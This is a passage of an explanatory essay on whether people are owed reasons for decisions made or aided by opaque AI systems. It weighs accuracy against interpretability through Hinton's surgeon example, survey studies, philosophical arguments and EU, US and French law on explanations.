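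*Abstention* means that a model passes a case to a person when its confidence is low. Suppose a model is confident in 80% of cases and gets 4% of those wrong, but gets 30% of the rest wrong. Its overall error rate is 9.2%. If people take over the uncertain 20% and get 15% of those cases wrong, the overall error rate falls to 6.2%. The gain depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its errors. Confidence was a poor guide in the asthma case because the records strongly supported a dangerous conclusion.

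A health insurer that Buijsman describes lets its model approve claims but not reject them. The company automatically pays claims that score high enough and regularly checks these payments. An employee assesses every other claim without the model's help, and many of these are paid as well. If the model wrongly gives a claim a high score, the insurer loses some money, but no customer is denied a valid claim. In breast screening, the worst mistake is to clear a woman who has cancer, so in the Swedish trial at least one radiologist read every examination, including those with the lowest rating.

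## Are people owed reasons even when an opaque system decides better?

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, posed a choice on Twitter between a human surgeon who cures 80% of cancer patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90% but is a black box. He asked whether people would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. Under a ban, ten fewer patients in every hundred would be cured, so anyone who supports one has to say why an explanation matters more than those cures.

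Rudin rejects choices of this kind. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* (2019), by Rudin and Joanna Radin, describes a conference audience that voted on a similar choice between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of killing the patient and an opaque robot with a 2% risk. All but one person chose the robot. Rudin and Radin object that the robot need not have been opaque. If engineers can build a readable system that performs equally well, the patient can have both the better odds and the explanation.

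"Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?" takes its evidence from the 2018 competition on FICO's credit data. The organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of how it worked, but one team submitted a fully interpretable model instead. Credit records are noisy tabular data, though, and on such data the accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes is usually small. A surgical robot has to analyse images, and there is weaker evidence that interpretable models can match black boxes on that task.

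Deborah Mayo (2022), in *The AI/ML Wars*, asks where the two success rates come from, since the most difficult patients may go to the human. Suppose both surgeons cure 95% of straightforward cases and 70% of difficult ones. If 80% of the AI surgeon's patients are straightforward cases, but only 40% of the human's are, the AI will cure 90% of its patients overall and the human 80%. A patient would still gain nothing by choosing the AI.

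Hinton's question is hard only if the rates come from comparable patients and no readable system reaches 90%. A hospital, court or bank in that position can give reasons only by deciding less accurately.

### What people choose when they cannot have both

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 non-experts. Participants valued interpretability across many uses of AI, and considered it more important when stakes were high and resources scarce. But when interpretability conflicted with accuracy, they put accuracy first, even under those conditions.

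For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), Van der Veer and colleagues ran two citizens' juries in the UK, with 18 people each. Each jury met for five days and voted on three systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. In the two healthcare scenarios, diagnosing strokes and matching donor kidneys to patients, 86% to 92% of the 36 jurors preferred accuracy, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*. In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors valued explainability as much as accuracy or more. One of their reasons was that explanations help people learn and improve their prospects.

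A rejected job applicant can use the reason for the rejection in the next application, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment now. That may explain part of the difference between the scenarios, but it explains the kidney votes less easily, because a patient passed over for a kidney might also want to challenge the decision.

A more recent survey of dermatology patients by Haggenmüller and colleagues, which *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* summarises, seems to contradict the juries. Explainability accounted for 26.6% of patients' preferences and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. Among patients who had used AI before, the figures were 29.5% and 16.0%. The survey was a *conjoint* study, which offers people imaginary systems that differ in several features and infers from their choices how much each feature matters. The usual measure is

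importance of a feature = (value of its best level − value of its worst level) / sum of these differences over all features.

The result therefore depends on the levels the researchers offer. Suppose a patient values each percentage point of accuracy at 1 unit and an explanation at 6. If the systems range from 90% to 95% accuracy, explainability ranks higher, by 6 units to 5. If they range from 75% to 95%, accuracy ranks higher, by 20 units to 6, although the patient's views are the same. The percentages alone do not show that patients would accept more missed cancers for explanations.

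In the same survey, 41.6% of patients said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their doctor could trace how it reached its decisions. This answer is harder to discount, because patients who refuse the system do not benefit from its accuracy.

These preferences matter to a hospital that wants people to use its system, but they do not settle what the hospital owes each patient. Most people can expect to gain from a more accurate system, so a majority may vote for it even if it leaves the few people it misjudges unable to object.

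### Contesting decisions and planning ahead

London and others who defend opaque systems judge a procedure by how often it gets the right result. Several philosophers reply that people can be owed reasons even when giving them would not improve the results. Buijsman brings their arguments together.

Kate Vredenburgh (2022) bases a right to explanation on *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's own interests. People need to know the rules in advance so they can pursue their goals within them. After a decision, they need to know what happened so they can get mistakes or unfairness corrected.

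One such mistake cost Glenn Rodriguez parole, as Rudin recounts in the slides *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*. The cause was a miscalculated score from COMPAS, the secret model that predicts reoffending. Staff enter 137 facts by hand for each person. If they get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one error in a survey is

1 − 0.99^137 = 75%.

A model that is accurate on average can still give a prisoner the wrong score because of a typing error in their file. A prisoner who can see the file can find the error, but to show that it changed the score, they also need to know how the model uses that entry.

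Planning ahead calls for a different kind of information. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, imagine a law school that admits everyone for whom

(admission test score / 100) + (undergraduate grade average / 2) > 3.5.

An applicant with a test score of 165 and a grade average of 3.5 has a total of 3.40. The applicant can calculate that a test score just above 175 or a grade average just above 3.7 would have been enough, and decide which to improve.

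Bram Vaassen (2022) makes a similar point about autonomy, arguing that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. On this view, being able to steer a result matters even if the result would have been the same anyway.

### Legitimate power

Seth Lazar (2024) argues that the power AI systems give some people over others has to meet standards of procedure and proper authority to be compatible with individual liberty, equal relations between citizens and collective self-government. Explanations help people to hold that power in check. A welfare office that always paid the right amount but never told anybody why would still fall short of these standards.

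Mayo describes how, when the pandemic prevented A-level exams in England, officials used an algorithm that took account of each school's past results. This raised scores at private schools and in wealthy areas, and lowered them for students from less advantaged areas. One student complained that effort did not matter because nobody expected people from their background to do well. That complaint would still have force even if using schools' past results made the grades more accurate on average.

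People can reject a rule even when they can read it, as they did here after the officials had published the method. But the students had to know that their school's record was being used before they could object to it. The government abandoned the grades within a week.

These arguments apply less well to Hinton's surgeon. A patient who knows the cure rates can accept the AI surgeon or choose the human one, whereas a prisoner cannot choose another parole board. Chan (2023) argues that respect for a patient's dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. A doctor can explain why surgery is advisable, and how often each surgeon succeeds, without explaining how the AI chooses each cut. The case for banning an opaque system is therefore stronger when an institution imposes the system's decisions on people than when patients freely accept the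 risk.

Even when decisions are imposed on people, some of the information they need is about the system as a whole. Buijsman and, separately, Loi and colleagues have proposed that institutions publish a system's goal, how its designers turned that goal into a technical target, and how well it performs, including any bias. Citizens could use this information to argue against a parole model without understanding its calculations. But a model with a good record can still misjudge a prisoner, and Buijsman now accepts that this information would not be enough to challenge a single decision.

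### People explain themselves poorly too

One objection to requiring reasons from a model is that people often cannot give their real reasons either. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* quotes Zerilli and colleagues, who observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent rationalisations afterwards. If a loan officer may refuse an applicant on a hunch and then come up with a respectable reason, it seems unfair to hold a model to a higher standard.

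Babic and Cohen reply with the principle that "ought" implies "can". We cannot require judges to report motives they cannot observe in themselves, so courts tolerate some rationalisation. An interpretable model does not have this limitation, because anyone can read off the calculation that produced the result. Babic and Cohen therefore see no excuse for accepting anything less than the real reasons when people can have them.

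But this reply supports readable models without showing that they are worth a loss of accuracy. In Babic and Cohen's invented data on 150 law school applicants, a linear model makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. A school that insists on real reasons would have to accept three more wrong decisions. Babic and Cohen acknowledge such trade-offs and argue that facing them openly is better than pretending that post-hoc explanations remove them.

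Buijsman points out that even an imperfect human explanation can be useful, because other people can judge whether the stated reasons support the decision. They can also compare it with later decisions. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who justifies harsh sentences for Black defendants by citing their lack of remorse, but never applies this standard to white defendants. Each explanation sounds acceptable on its own, and the discrimination shows only across many cases. Defence lawyers can make that comparison only if the judge has to state a reason each time.

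### The bait and switch

The other objection is that lawmakers want people to receive the reasons for a decision, but current explanations give them an approximation fitted afterwards. Babic and Cohen call this a "bait and switch" in their title.

In the law school example, the neural network separates admitted from rejected applicants along a curve. A LIME-style explanation replaces the curve with a straight line that fits well near one applicant. One such line implies that an applicant with a test score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires about 3.4. An applicant who trusted the line would reapply with a grade average of 3.2 and be surprised by another rejection.

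Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere by design". They compare LIME with a court clerk who has to explain why a judge denied somebody parole. The clerk notices that everyone granted parole that morning had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the lack of one as the reason. The pattern is real, but it may have played no part in the judge's decision. If everyone granted parole had worn a blue shirt, that would have fitted the decisions equally well.

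The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield disputes that people need the actual reasons for a decision. By Babic and Cohen's account, she holds that a bank can justify refusing a loan with any legitimate reason consistent with the data, such as a low credit score. Babic and Cohen answer with the example of two pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but tells the second pilot that the gap between the planes had grown too large. Both are good reasons to slow down, but the second pilot will now misjudge what the leader does in the next cloud. Similarly, a refused borrower who isn't told the actual reason may pay off the wrong debt.

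The pilots show that people who have to plan need accurate reasons, but not that every post-hoc explanation is inaccurate. Babic and Cohen limit their criticism to LIME, SHAP and similar methods. A bank can check a counterfactual explanation by rerunning its model, and could promise to honour it for six months, even if the model is retrained, so that the applicant can rely on it.

Babic and Cohen also go too far when they treat giving different people different explanations as a sign of insincerity. If a model counts debt against applicants only when their income is low, true explanations will mention debt to some applicants and not to others.

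*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) challenges the assumption that opacity is one problem with one solution. It argues that an approximate explanation can still help doctors understand how a system's outputs vary with its inputs and justify their decisions to others. This is a reasonable defence of explanations as one tool among several, but it gives less support to sending them to people as the reasons for a decision, since an approximation may be wrong in the recipient's case.

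### Explaining the decision instead of the system

If people are owed reasons and today's methods often fail to supply them, a strict rule would bar opaque systems from every important decision. Two philosophers avoid this conclusion by asking what needs explaining.

Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that whether a decision needs explaining depends on its context and the harm it could do, not on who or what makes it. A bank that refuses a mortgage owes the applicant reasons whether a person or a model decided, but nobody is owed an explanation of how a phone sorts holiday photographs. A general rule that AI must be explainable would therefore cover many systems whose decisions don't need explaining.

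Robbins also argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable for the decision. If the bank knows that, he says, it can write the rules itself and has no need for machine learning. But he overlooks the difference between choosing the considerations and weighing them. A bank may know that it should consider late payments and debt but not race, and still need thousands of past loans to learn how many points to deduct for each late payment. A GAM can learn those weights and remain readable.

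Buijsman builds on the idea that the decision is what matters, arguing that people should be able to explain the final decision fully without referring to the opaque model, even if the model helped them reach it. This is possible with the sepsis, breast screening and insurance systems described earlier, because doctors can justify a diagnosis with test results or a further examination, and an employee can give reasons for every rejected claim.

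According to Buijsman, these arrangements also meet the demands of Vredenburgh, Vaassen and Lazar. Customers can discuss a rejected claim with the employee who decided it, and the insurer can tell them in advance what standards it applies. The proposal counts against systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, such as a model that recommends refusing a loan when the loan officer merely confirms its recommendation.

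The opaque model still has some unexplained influence. If the sepsis system never suggests a certain disease, the doctor may not test for it, and the patient's records will contain no reason for the omission. A woman called back for tests only because of an AI alarm waits anxiously with no explanation beyond the alarm. Buijsman's answer is strongest where the unexplained step is easy to reverse or, like an approved claim, gives the person what they wanted.

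Hinton's surgeon does not fit this pattern, because the AI carries out the operation itself. The patient's informed consent must then serve most of the purposes that explanations serve elsewhere.

### European data protection law

The law has so far followed Robbins more closely than Rudin. It mostly regulates what people must be told about a decision and leaves the choice of model open. When a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation's non-binding preamble also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether that right existed.

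The EU Court of Justice resolved much of that dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

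The Court also dealt with trade secrets, whose disclosure is one of the risks companies cite against giving explanations. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision generally did.

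The GDPR therefore does not require an interpretable model, and it allows post-hoc explanations. But the words "actually applied" set a high standard, which a surrogate model would seem to fail if it gives the wrong reason for refusing a customer.

A company cannot always avoid these rules by having a person sign off on the result. In 2023, the Court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. But when a person actually makes the decision with a model's help, Article 15(1)(h) does not guarantee the same information.

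### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of that gap, since it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. It gives the person affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

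Article 86 requires reasons for a decision and an account of what the system contributed to it. It does not require an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation of the model's calculations. An insurer that followed Buijsman's proposal could probably comply by saying that the model had sent the claim to an employee and giving the employee's reasons for rejecting it. If a bank officer just follows a model's recommendation, it is harder to see how the bank could state the main elements of the decision without explaining the model.

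The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for the listed high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest. Those duties include designing a system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output. The proposal did not change the start date for Article 86, but a bank may find it hard to explain a decision before its supplier has to help it interpret the system.

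Hinton's AI surgeon would probably fall outside Article 86, because the Act treats many medical devices as high-risk under a separate list that the article's right to an explanation does not cover.

### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must give reasons whether or not they use AI. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet the lender's internal standards. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Lenders usually give at most four reasons.

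A lender may give a reason as short as "length of residence" without saying how it counted against the applicant, so the applicant may not learn what change would be enough for approval. In this respect, US law requires less than Vredenburgh's forward-looking right.

The official interpretation lets a lender that uses a points score list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 10 points for payment history and 5 for savings. People who only just passed average 25 and 22, so the shortfalls are 15 and 17, and savings come first. All applicants average 30 and 20, so the shortfalls are 20 and 15, and payment history comes first. SHAP explanations also depend on the choice of background data, but a lender with a points score can at least calculate the shortfalls exactly.

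The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, applied it to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It noted that post-hoc explanations are approximations and lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. In 2023 it added that lenders may not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if that reason does not reflect the actual one.

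The Bureau has since reduced its reliance on guidance and withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Regulation B still requires lenders to give reasons, and its official interpretation still requires those reasons to be accurate. A lender therefore owes accurate reasons whether or not the Bureau still supports a particular circular.

| Law | Interpretable model | Post-hoc explanation | What the person must be able to learn |
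|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Not required | Allowed if it describes what was actually applied | How their data led to the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not required | Not required | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US credit law | Not required | Allowed if it gives the actual reasons | The specific, principal reasons for refusal |

### Laws that go further

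France comes closer to requiring a readable model when public bodies make decisions about individuals. Under a 2016 law, a citizen can ask how, and how much, an algorithm contributed to a decision and what data it used. They can also ask for the parameters applied to their case and, where appropriate, the weights. The right also covers algorithms that only assist an official. An office that uses a points score can answer easily, but one that uses a large neural network could list millions of weights without the citizen learning anything from them.

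Babic and Cohen oppose a general requirement to use interpretable models because it could hold back innovation too much. They tentatively accept a ban on opaque models in some cases where democratic freedoms or procedural justice are at stake.

Rudin has proposed a different rule, that nobody may use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Hinton's surgeon would remain legal as long as no interpretable system matched its cure rate, and nobody would have to give up accuracy to get reasons. Mayo notes that such a rule would have to specify how to establish accuracy and reliability. Somebody would also have to look for the interpretable model, and a company that sells a black box has little incentive to find one that would take its product off the market.
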